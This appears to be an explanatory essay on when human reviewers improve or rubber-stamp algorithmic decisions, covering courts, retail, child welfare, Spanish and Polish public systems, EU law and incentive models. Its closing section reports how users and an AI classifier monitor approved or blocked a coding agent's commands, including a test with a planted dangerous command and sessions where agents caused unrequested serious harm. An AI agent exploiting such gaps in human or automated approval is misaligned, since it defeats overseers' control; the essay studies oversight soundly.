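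Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, so a deterrent that halved everyone's overrides would restrain the best judges as much as the worst. Exempting the best judges would be difficult. Good judges tended to stay good from the first half of their cases to the second, but the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify them reliably. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference.

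Research in other fields is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that physicians and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more.

### Merchants who knew more about new products

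In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. The merchants overrode 71% of the tool's recommendations, according to *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022). Their overrides raised profits on products with growing sales but lowered them on mature and declining ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet take this as a sign that merchants have a bigger advantage when the software has little sales history to learn from.

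A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants adjust the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, which then calculated stock levels. Profitability was 4.92% higher than with no human intervention. Letting merchants change only the forecasts may have helped, but the experiments could have differed in other ways. The merchants adjusted the forecasts for about 80% of established products, so they don't seem to have succeeded by intervening rarely.

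The gains were again uneven. The merchants' adjustments cut the average squared forecast error by 61% for growth products, which made up only 3% of the range, but barely changed it for established products. The top 30% of products by the previous year's gross profit accounted for about 107% of the total gain, because adjustments to the other 70% lost money on balance. Making those products harder to adjust would have raised profits slightly and saved the merchants a lot of work.

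In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues work out when a knowledgeable person improves a forecast. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's adjustment, so that the error after review is ε + η. Its variance is

Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η).

The second term is the noise that every adjustment adds. The third term is negative if merchants tend to adjust downwards when the algorithm is too high and upwards when it is too low. Review reduces the variance only if Cov(ε, η) is below −½ Var(η). In the experiment, the added noise was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so review lowered the variance by roughly 1,770. If the covariance had been −1,000, the merchants would still have tended to adjust in the right direction, but their forecasts would have been less accurate than the algorithm's.

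### Hotline workers who overrode wrong scores

Unlike the judges and the merchants, the call workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline needed permission to override, and a software fault makes it possible to see how they handled wrong scores. After the county introduced its risk tool in August 2016, faulty database queries fed it zeros in place of some facts about families. Most of the scores workers saw were still correct or nearly so, but some calls got the "mandatory screen-in" label by mistake and others should have had it but didn't.

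De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Workers declined to investigate 43% of the calls labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 34% of all calls labelled mandatory, even though each of these overrides required a supervisor's approval.

The workers could do this without noticing the fault. They heard the caller's account, could look up the family's correct records, and had experience making decisions without a score. Anyone who gave this evidence some weight would disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones.

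Workers were better at correcting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the others. This is good evidence that the hotline workers had picked out families who needed help, because it doesn't assume the recalculated score was correct.

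Workers may have corrected inflated scores less well than scores that were too low because they worried more about leaving a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation. This is more likely than the explanation that they needed approval to close a high-scoring call but not to investigate a low-scoring one. They also did little to correct inflated scores in the middle of the range, where they could close a call without approval.

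This evidence shows that workers can still correct errors when overriding carries some burden. If getting approval is as burdensome as *f* = 0.4 in the threshold model, a worker has to be 70% sure that the label is wrong, and a worker with the family's real records on screen may well be surer than that. Approval might also protect the worker, since a supervisor who agrees to close a call shares the blame if the child later comes to harm.

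However, the study can't show how many corrections the approval rule prevented, because it had no comparison group that could override mandatory labels freely. Workers still investigated more than half of the mislabelled calls. Some of those investigations were probably justified, since workers had to consider more than the score, but the approval rule may have caused others.

### Giving advice the same weight every time

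The hotline workers departed from the tool more often when it was wrong, but many people are less selective. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, find that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

Suppose a stock manager always gives the algorithm's forecast a weight of 70% and their own a weight of 30%. In an ordinary week, the algorithm correctly forecasts 100 sales and the manager guesses 120, so the final forecast is 106. In another week, the manager knows about a promotion that the algorithm has no data on, and correctly expects 200 sales. The algorithm still forecasts 100, so the final forecast is 130. The manager should have accepted the algorithm's forecast in the first week and almost ignored it in the second.

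An override cost that raised the algorithm's weight to 90% would cut the error in ordinary weeks from 6 to 2 but raise it in promotion weeks from 70 to 90. It would reduce the total error only if there were more than five ordinary weeks for every promotion week. If the manager were instead encouraged to override more, and the weight fell to 50%, the error would rise to 10 in ordinary weeks and fall to 50 in promotion weeks. Neither change would help the manager learn to treat the two kinds of week differently.

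In the researchers' first online experiment, participants forecast demand for 20 products using an algorithm's predictions. Constant weighting increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, participants could see which facts the algorithm took into account, which presumably made it easier to recognise what it was missing, and their error fell by 25%. In a third, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which reduced error by 34%. These two remedies worked by making people more selective, and neither required changing the drawbacks of overriding.

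### Knowing only what the algorithm knows

Being selective about when to override helps little if the reviewer has nothing to add. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this with an overlap coefficient, λ, the share of the algorithm's information that the reviewer already has. If the algorithm draws on ten clues about a patient and the doctor already knows nine, λ is 0.9.

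The doctor may make things worse by counting the shared clues twice. A doctor who sees a worrying blood test, and then a worrying prediction based largely on the same test, may treat the prediction as a second opinion. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect. They measure the strength of each source by its precision, the inverse of its variance. If τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows at the start, τ_H that of the human's information and τ_A that of the algorithm's, the expected squared error of a person who ignores the overlap is

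1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

When all three precisions are 1, the reviewer and the algorithm each have an expected squared error of 0.50 alone. Together they do as follows:

| Overlap (λ) | Reviewer who allows for the overlap | Reviewer who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 0.53 |

With no overlap, combining the two sources cuts the error by a third. At 90% overlap, even an ideal reviewer barely improves on the algorithm, and one who ignores the overlap does worse than either the unaided human or the algorithm alone. Amin and colleagues prove that above a certain level of overlap, 75% in this example, a reviewer who ignores it can never beat both the unaided human and the algorithm, however accurate the algorithm is.

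This theoretical result fits the field evidence fairly well, although the paper doesn't measure overlap in any real profession. The bail judges worked from a report that contained most of the information the tool used, and most of them did worse than the tool. The merchants did best with new products, for which the software had little data. A deterrent to overriding does little harm if the reviewer has almost no information that the algorithm lacks.

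### Which overrides a cost removes

If all errors are equally bad, discouraging overrides improves decisions when more than half of the overrides it prevents would have been harmful. The average quality of a reviewer's overrides isn't enough to determine this, because reviewers mostly give up the overrides they feel least sure about. The effect therefore depends on whether those are also the ones most likely to be wrong.

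In this hypothetical example, three reviewers would each make 100 overrides, but an added burden deters them from making the 60 they are least sure of. The last two columns show errors corrected minus errors created.

| Reviewer | Right among the 40 surest | Right among the other 60 | Net benefit without the cost | Net benefit with the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows when they are right | 36 | 42 | +56 | +32 |
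| Overconfident, but surer when right | 30 | 15 | −10 | +20 |
| Confidence is uninformative | 18 | 27 | −10 | −4 |

The reviewer who knows when they are right overrides only when the algorithm is probably wrong, so even the overrides they are unsure about do more good than harm. The penalty for overriding makes this reviewer's remaining overrides more accurate, as generally happens when overrides become rarer, but it nearly halves the benefit of having a reviewer.

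For an overconfident reviewer, the same deterrent turns overriding from a net loss into a net gain. Such overconfidence may be common. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information rather than because they underrated the AI. The researchers favored letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leaving the uncertain ones to people, who would still see its prediction. This removes many harmful overrides without making people afraid to use their judgment in the remaining cases.

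When a reviewer's confidence is unrelated to whether they are right, pressure to comply deters good and bad overrides in the same proportion. For this reviewer, whose overrides are right 45% of the time, it reduces the net errors added from 10 to 4, but the institution would still do better to follow the algorithm every time. If 60% of the overrides were right, the same pressure would reduce the net errors corrected from 20 to 8.

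The overconfident reviewer and the one with uninformative confidence have the same record of 45 right overrides out of 100. An institution could tell them apart by asking reviewers to note how sure they are when they override, then checking whether the surer overrides turn out better. Angelova and colleagues had no such notes for the bail judges, so their results show that for most of the judges, overriding did harm on balance, but not whether moderately discouraging overrides would have left mainly good ones.

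An institution can also target the kinds of override that tend to go wrong. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study by Sun and colleagues of Alibaba's warehouses, where software recommends a box size for each order. The software didn't account for goods that can be folded or squashed, so packers could sometimes use a smaller box. Other packers chose a bigger box than recommended, perhaps to save effort. Requiring a reason only for bigger boxes would discourage that choice without deterring packers from using smaller boxes when the goods fit. Sun and colleagues instead changed the recommendations for orders that packers seemed likely to override, which reduced overrides by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. If packers had been afraid to depart from the software, the researchers would have had far fewer overrides to learn from.

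## Does a low override rate mean that review has failed?

Regulators, auditors and journalists often use override rates to judge whether human review is working, because the rates are easy to collect. A low rate can mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping the algorithm's recommendations, but it can also mean that the algorithm is accurate and few of its recommendations need overriding.

In this hypothetical example, three reviewers each override 50 of 1,000 recommendations. A reviewer "doubts" a recommendation if they would say privately that it is probably wrong.

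| | Accurate algorithm, alert reviewer | Inattentive reviewer | Reviewer afraid to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's errors | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Recommendations the reviewer doubts | 50 | 50 | 180 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Corrective overrides | 45 | 45 | 48 |
| Harmful overrides | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong decisions remaining | 10 | 160 | 154 |

The inattentive and fearful reviewers leave at least 15 times as many wrong decisions as the alert one. Auditing their overrides wouldn't reveal the problem, because at least 90% of each reviewer's overrides are right.

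The override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected. Reviewers who override 5% of recommendations can't have corrected more than 5 errors per 100 cases. That is at most a quarter of the errors if the algorithm is wrong 20% of the time, but it could be all of them if the algorithm is wrong 5% of the time. The override rate therefore means little without a separate estimate of how often the algorithm is wrong.

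### Spain's domestic-violence scores

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a current or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, marking each of 35 risk indicators (in the 2019 version) as present or absent. The system adds up their weights and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", which determines how much protection the woman gets. At the lowest levels, officers occasionally check on her discreetly, and at the highest they give her an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

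The European Data Protection Supervisor's brief *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that an external audit found officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. But the audit, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), took this figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, couldn't check the figure because the Spanish interior ministry never gave it the system's data.

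The figure is also from 2014. The police have since adopted new versions of the questionnaire, and the share of active cases at the lowest risk level fell from 68% in 2015 to 45% in 2021. Officers may now agree with the system more or less often than they did then.

Officers can raise a risk level but can't lower it. If the same rule applied in 2014, the 95% includes every case where an officer thought the system overstated the danger. It may also include unrecorded overrides, because an officer who disagrees with the result could go back and mark another indicator as present, and the file would then show agreement.

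Officers agree with VioGén 95% of the time, and Eticas concludes that they are delegating their judgment to it. That is plausible, but they would also agree that often if the system were usually right. Outsiders have little way to check, because most studies of VioGén come from researchers who helped to develop it. As of 2024, the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report.

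Some evidence suggests inattention. Eticas cites a 2020 study which observed that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload. The idea that officers are afraid to raise the risk level is more speculative. Raising it commits the police to more protection, and VioGén's designers set the thresholds partly to fit the resources available. An officer who raises many levels might therefore have to answer for the extra work, but the audit has no direct evidence of this.

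### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

The evidence from Poland is clearer. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups based on 24 pieces of information. A person's group determined what help they could apply for, and centres offered little to the roughly 30% of people in the third group. A clerk could accept or change each assignment. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics suggest that clerks changed just under 1 in 100.

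Clerks in Poland mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, according to AlgorithmWatch, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The rules also made it difficult to change a person's category, according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018). Inattention and deterrents to overriding were therefore both present, and the statistics can't show how much each contributed to the low override rate.

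Confidence in the algorithm is unlikely to explain the low override rate. In the Polish government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The country's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third group.

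None of this measures how often a profile was wrong. But clerks who changed 1% of profiles could have corrected half of the errors only if the algorithm got no more than 2% of profiles wrong. That error rate would be remarkably low for a tool that recorded a person's main obstacle to finding work as one of 22 preset answers.

Clerks also differed in ways that the national average does not show. HIIG reports that many treated the computer's answer as final, while others used it as one part of a broader diagnosis or adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person's expectations. If 90% of offices never changed a profile and the other 10% changed one in ten, the national rate would be 1%. *How Context Matters*, a study of Polish caseworkers, likewise concludes in its abstract that oversight depended on policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

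### Telling the causes apart

Seeded errors would distinguish the alert reviewer in the table, who corrects 90% of errors, from the inattentive and fearful ones, who correct less than a quarter. Airport security already uses a version of this test, called Threat Image Projection. The software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. This would be harder in a hospital, because someone would have to stop each uncorrected error before it reached a patient.

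Seeded errors can't distinguish inattention from fear, since inattentive and fearful reviewers would both leave most of the errors uncorrected. Seeding also tests only for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. And if fearful reviewers suspect a test, they may correct the errors because the institution clearly wants them to, but they might still accept real errors afterward.

A second person can also judge a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. In the example, the second person would find errors in about 16% of the decisions where the inattentive or fearful reviewer followed the algorithm, compared with 0.5% for the alert reviewer. The sample has to include cases where the reviewer followed the algorithm, because almost all the remaining errors are in those cases.

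The EDPS recommends taking larger samples where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also warns that sampling finds errors only after a decision has taken effect and can miss errors in cases outside the sample. Small samples are unreliable when errors are rare. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none of the errors.

A disagreement between the two reviewers doesn't prove that the first was wrong. The first may have spoken to the defendant or examined the patient, while the second has only the file. Agreement can also be misleading if both reviewers share their employer's priorities. The EDPS describes an experiment on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

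An institution can also compare outcomes when reviewers followed the algorithm with outcomes when they overrode it. This doesn't require a second opinion, but overridden cases usually differ from the rest, and the decision itself can change the outcome. If an officer raises a woman's risk level and no attack follows, either the extra protection worked or she didn't need it. Police can't ethically leave a control group unprotected to find out which. Police data also show new arrests and convictions but not every assault.

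Asking reviewers about their private doubts is the best way to distinguish inattention from fear. In the example, both reviewers override 50 recommendations, but the inattentive one doubts 50 and the fearful one doubts 180. Reviewers may not answer honestly, though, because admitting to a doubt they didn't act on creates a record that they knowingly let a possible error through. They need good reason to trust that their answers will stay confidential. Being asked may also make them check recommendations more carefully than usual.

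Fear can also look like inattention on this measure, because reviewers who fear being penalized for overriding may stop looking for errors. To detect this, an institution could waive the penalty in a random set of cases and see whether reviewers then report more doubts.

The EDPS suggests asking reviewers to record a decision before they see the system's output. This shows how often they change their minds, but not why, and some changes will be justified deference to the system. An institution that can run only one exercise would probably learn most from a blind review of randomly chosen cases in which reviewers followed the system, along with confidential questions to the original reviewers about the same cases. The blind review would give an estimate of how many errors survive, and the reviewers' answers would help explain why.

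### How errors disappear from the records

Without such tests, an institution sees little more than its own final decisions. When a reviewer follows a wrong recommendation, the file looks much like one where the recommendation was right.

Institutions may overestimate an algorithm's accuracy if they measure it by how often the final decision matches its recommendation. By this measure, the algorithm is 95% accurate in all three columns of the table, although in two of them it is right only 80% of the time. If harsher consequences for overriding led the fearful reviewer to make only 10 overrides, the algorithm's measured accuracy would rise to 99%, even though more of its errors would go uncorrected. If developers then trained a new version on those decisions, it would learn the uncorrected errors as right answers.

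Rare overrides also make it harder to learn what kinds of mistakes an algorithm makes. If a job centre profiles 1,000 people and changes 1% of the results, it has only ten overrides to study. That is too few to tell, for example, whether the tool misjudges people with a particular disability.

Even a reviewer who tries to learn from results may see only some of them. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a person supervising a machine that repeatedly recommends whether to act, for example whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor tries to make the best choice for each patient and updates their opinion of the machine as results come in. But they learn whether the machine was right only when they act, because without a biopsy there is no result to compare with the recommendation. The paper calls this verification bias.

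Suppose a tool recommends biopsies for 100 of 1,000 patients and advises against them for the rest, and a doctor follows every recommendation. The biopsies find 80 cancers, but 40 of the patients who weren't biopsied also have cancer. The hospital's records show that the doctor and the tool always agreed, that 80% of the biopsies found cancer, and that there were no known misses. The tool actually missed a third of the cancers. The biopsy records would look the same if it had missed none, so collecting more of them wouldn't show whether the tool misses cancers. Some of the missed cancers will be diagnosed later, but perhaps at another hospital, where nobody connects them with the tool.

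If the doctor biopsied 30 patients against the tool's advice and found 12 cancers, these overrides would show the hospital that the tool misses cancers. Penalizing doctors when such biopsies prove unnecessary would discourage overrides and so remove one of the few checks on the tool's mistakes.

Overriding can also hide a machine's mistakes and successes, as when a doctor skips a recommended biopsy and never learns whether the tool was right to recommend it. In the model, a supervisor may continue to overrule the machine occasionally and never learn which of them is better, or may wrongly conclude that the machine is better. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) explains that people who persistently override a machine may therefore lack the chance to learn how good it is, rather than inherently mistrust machines.

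### What European law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

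These articles address automation bias by name but compliance bias only indirectly. Someone with the authority to override a system may still expect to suffer for doing so, as Polish clerks did. The EDPS gives another example in Robodebt, Australia's scheme from 2016 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Employees could in theory reject the system's debt notices, but performance targets rewarded them for issuing large numbers of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.

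The EDPS brief addresses the problem more directly, though it offers no legal interpretation. It says that reviewers may fear the consequences of an override, "particularly if the system's recommendation is later found to be correct". These consequences are the penalty for a failed override in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. The brief concludes that reviewers have real power over a system only if they don't fear explicit or implicit consequences from their employer for overriding it. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it advises organisations to treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself.

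Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, but amendments have postponed this to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the new date covers uses in education, employment and law enforcement, while AI used in safety components of products under EU safety law has until 2 August 2028. Even once Article 14 applies, a simple points system like VioGén's may not count as AI under the Act.

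The EU's data protection law already restricts solely automated decisions. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused a loan to a person scored by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender makes the final decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

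The ruling prevents a company from avoiding the restriction by having someone else sign off on the score. It also makes a very low override rate legally important, as evidence that the score effectively decides the outcome. But the ruling doesn't depend on why people follow the score. A lender may "draw strongly" on a score because it is accurate and staff trust it, or because staff are afraid to depart from it. The ruling therefore helps to identify who is really making the decision, but not whether the review is any good. It also doesn't directly govern police systems such as VioGén, which come under a separate EU directive.

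*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should continuously and rigorously assess whether human control works, because otherwise oversight may fail to protect people or even make things worse for them.

### Do oversight rules legitimise bad algorithms?

Green argues that oversight rules can do harm by creating a false sense of security. Green examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and concluded that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although most research suggests otherwise. Governments can then justify using a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews its output, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

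The Polish case fits this argument well. The tool was officially advisory because a clerk had the final say, but clerks corrected at most a few of its mistakes. It also had problems that a clerk could not fix by changing one person's profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, found that the algorithm departed from the law it was supposed to apply, largely because of decisions that the labour ministry and other public officials made out of public view.

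Other institutions forced the change. The campaign group Fundacja Panoptykon gathered statistics from 100 labour offices, went to court and published the scoring rules. The human rights commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system used. The government then abolished it.

Green proposes making this kind of scrutiny routine. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to justify its choice in writing and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval. Human review could continue where it had proved useful. People can sometimes oversee algorithms well, as did the law students who caught most of an AI assistant's errors.

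One reply to Green is that review has purposes besides catching errors, such as giving people a way to contest a decision and making someone accountable for it. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) describes human intervention as a legal safeguard for the rights of the people affected, provided that the person intervening has the competence and authority to change the result. People who contest a decision can also supply information that only they have. A job seeker, for example, can tell the clerk that an illness has ended, so the clerk doesn't have to discover the mistake alone. The overall override rate is a poor measure of this benefit. A better measure is how often officials change contested decisions and whether they are right to do so.

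But people can contest a decision only if they know about it and have somewhere to complain. The VioGén victims whom the New York Times interviewed rarely knew that an algorithm had played a role in their cases. Polish profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Even when people can appeal, many don't, as the Medicare Advantage figures showed.

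The case for allowing appeals is therefore strong, but it doesn't justify approving an algorithm on the assumption that reviewers will catch its errors. Whoever hears the appeal has to be free to overturn the decision. Officials who expect trouble for changing a result have the same reason to uphold a wrong decision on appeal as the first reviewer had to follow the algorithm.

Accountability can make this worse if it means finding an individual to blame. The EDPS warns against making reviewers scapegoats for a system's failures. It recommends that investigators look at the tools, alerts and procedures reviewers had, and not only at why a particular person failed to stop the error. Those who designed the system and set the rules for overriding it would then share responsibility for the result.

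## Does human review weaken as AI systems become more capable?

As an AI system becomes more accurate, even a good reviewer has fewer reasons to override it. More worryingly, reviewers may also miss a growing share of the mistakes that remain. This could happen because errors become too rare to be worth looking for, because they become harder to recognise, or because overrides become harder to justify to other people. Theory and experiments both suggest that reviewers become less careful when errors are rare. The evidence that capable systems make subtler errors is thinner, and the claim that overrides become harder to justify is mostly an inference.

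### Paying people to look for rare errors

*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reports that as an AI's errors become rarer, a firm has to pay people more to keep checking for them. Wharton's Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

The problem arises because a firm may see whether the final answer is right but not how carefully the reviewer checked it. Suppose checking a case takes effort the reviewer values at $1 and always reveals any error, and the firm pays a bonus for every correct answer. A reviewer who accepts the AI's output without reading it still gets the bonus whenever the AI is right. Checking is therefore worth the effort only if the bonus multiplied by the AI's error rate is at least $1.

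| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per correct answer | Chance of earning it without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | 90% |
| 1% | $100 | 99% |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | 99.9% |

At an error rate of 1%, a $1 check is worth making if an error would do more than $100 of damage. But the firm has to pay $100 per case for that check, so it comes out ahead only if an error would cost it more than $10,000. When an error would cost between $100 and $10,000, the firm skips the check, even though the $1 checks would cost less than the damage they prevent. Bastani and Cachon expect some firms to delay adopting better AI, some to rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, and some to prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

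The example assumes that reviewers correct every error they find. If fear of blame stops them from correcting half of those errors, checking earns them half as much, and the bonus has to double.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem affects every payment rule that depends only on accuracy. Random spot checks don't solve it, because a randomly chosen case is unlikely to contain an error. Bonuses for overall accuracy and comparisons between reviewers fail too. With a fixed bonus per correct answer, the pay needed grows in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. For more elaborate rules, they prove only that the pay needed grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, possibly much more slowly.

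The proof depends on the assumption that pay never falls below zero. If a firm could fine reviewers $100 for every error they missed, the fine would create the same incentive as the $100 bonus, and a careful reviewer would never pay it. Malpractice liability works a little like this. But few employees could afford the $1,000 fine that an error rate of 0.1% would require, and fear of the fine might lead reviewers to override correct answers to be safe.

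Yin and colleagues propose a cheaper solution, paying reviewers a bonus for each seeded error they correct. In the example above, seeding errors in 5% of cases and paying $20 for each correction would make a check worth $1 to the reviewer. The bonuses would cost the firm about $1 per case, no matter how rarely the AI itself made mistakes.

Seeding errors works only if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. The model also assumes that reviewers never change a correct answer to a wrong one. In practice, a bonus for corrections with no penalty for false alarms would encourage them to do so. Yin and colleagues apply their scheme to data labelling, where seeded errors are easy to remove afterwards.

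Firms can also reduce the cost of vigilance by using AI with predictable weaknesses. If an AI makes one error per 100 cases and the error could be in any of them, the firm has to offer $100 on each case, or about $10,000 in total. If the error always falls within a recognisable group of ten cases, the error rate in that group is 10%, and the firm needs to offer only $10 on each, or $100 in total. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls knowing when to leave a task to AI and when to step in "an incredibly powerful skill".

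### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua had earlier argued in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better AI can lead to worse decisions, and tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job, judging candidates only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an OECD survey of maths skills, so Dell'Acqua knew which candidates were good at maths. Each recruiter had a perfect AI, a good one, a worse one or none. They knew which type they had and had an incentive to choose well.

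Recruiters with higher-quality AI judged applicants less accurately than those with lower-quality AI. Those with lower-quality AI spent longer on each résumé, put in more effort and were less likely to automatically select the candidate it recommended. They also got better at working with their AI over time.

In Dell'Acqua's model, the reviewer weighs the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. Suppose checking always reveals the right answer, and the reviewer minds the effort as much as a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI errs 15% of the time, the reviewer checks every case and makes no mistakes. If it errs 8% of the time, the reviewer stops checking, and 8% of decisions are wrong. If it errs only 0.1% of the time, skipping the check makes almost no difference to accuracy. A better AI can therefore make decisions less accurate by leading the reviewer to stop checking, but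 further improvement after that point makes them more accurate.

Experienced recruiters account for most of the effect in the experiment, and slacking doesn't fully explain it. They used their own judgment to improve on the weaker AI, but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was very good. Recruiters with the perfect AI would have made no mistakes if they had always followed it, so any override in that group was harmful. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from recruiters who overestimated their own judgment.

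People don't always defer to good AI. In a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and colleagues, the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, but those who could use it did about as well on average as those who couldn't. Wharton reports that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and didn't account for the overlap between its information and their own.

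A reviewer who checks less may be using their time well. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker who divides limited effort among projects. As the AI improves, the worker spends less effort on each project and completes more of them. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, total output always rises. If they overrate the AI, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. If they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly.

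In Dell'Acqua's experiment, every recruiter had the same 44 applications, so recruiters who spent less effort on each one couldn't review more. A hospital that used the time saved to see more patients might reasonably accept a little less checking per patient. The danger is that staff will overestimate the AI, which is especially likely when they rarely learn about the errors they let through.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

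An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, and a person may have to approve some of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Later that year, in August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%.

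The share of requests that users rejected fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have been paying less attention, but the agent may also have been making better requests, or different people may have been using it. Many users had also stopped reviewing some actions altogether. By June 2026, 62% had either turned off the permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

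An experiment provides better evidence of inattention. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Testers blocked the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this drop may reflect differences between testers, since those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

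"Auto mode", in which a second AI model decides whether to allow each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too, so human review would have added even less protection than expected from that rate.

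Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. The August post announces that auto mode will replace manual approval as the default on several plans, and it promotes auto mode partly on the grounds that the agent can work longer without interruption. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, so they may have reviewed less carefully than a developer whose company's database was at risk.

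Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

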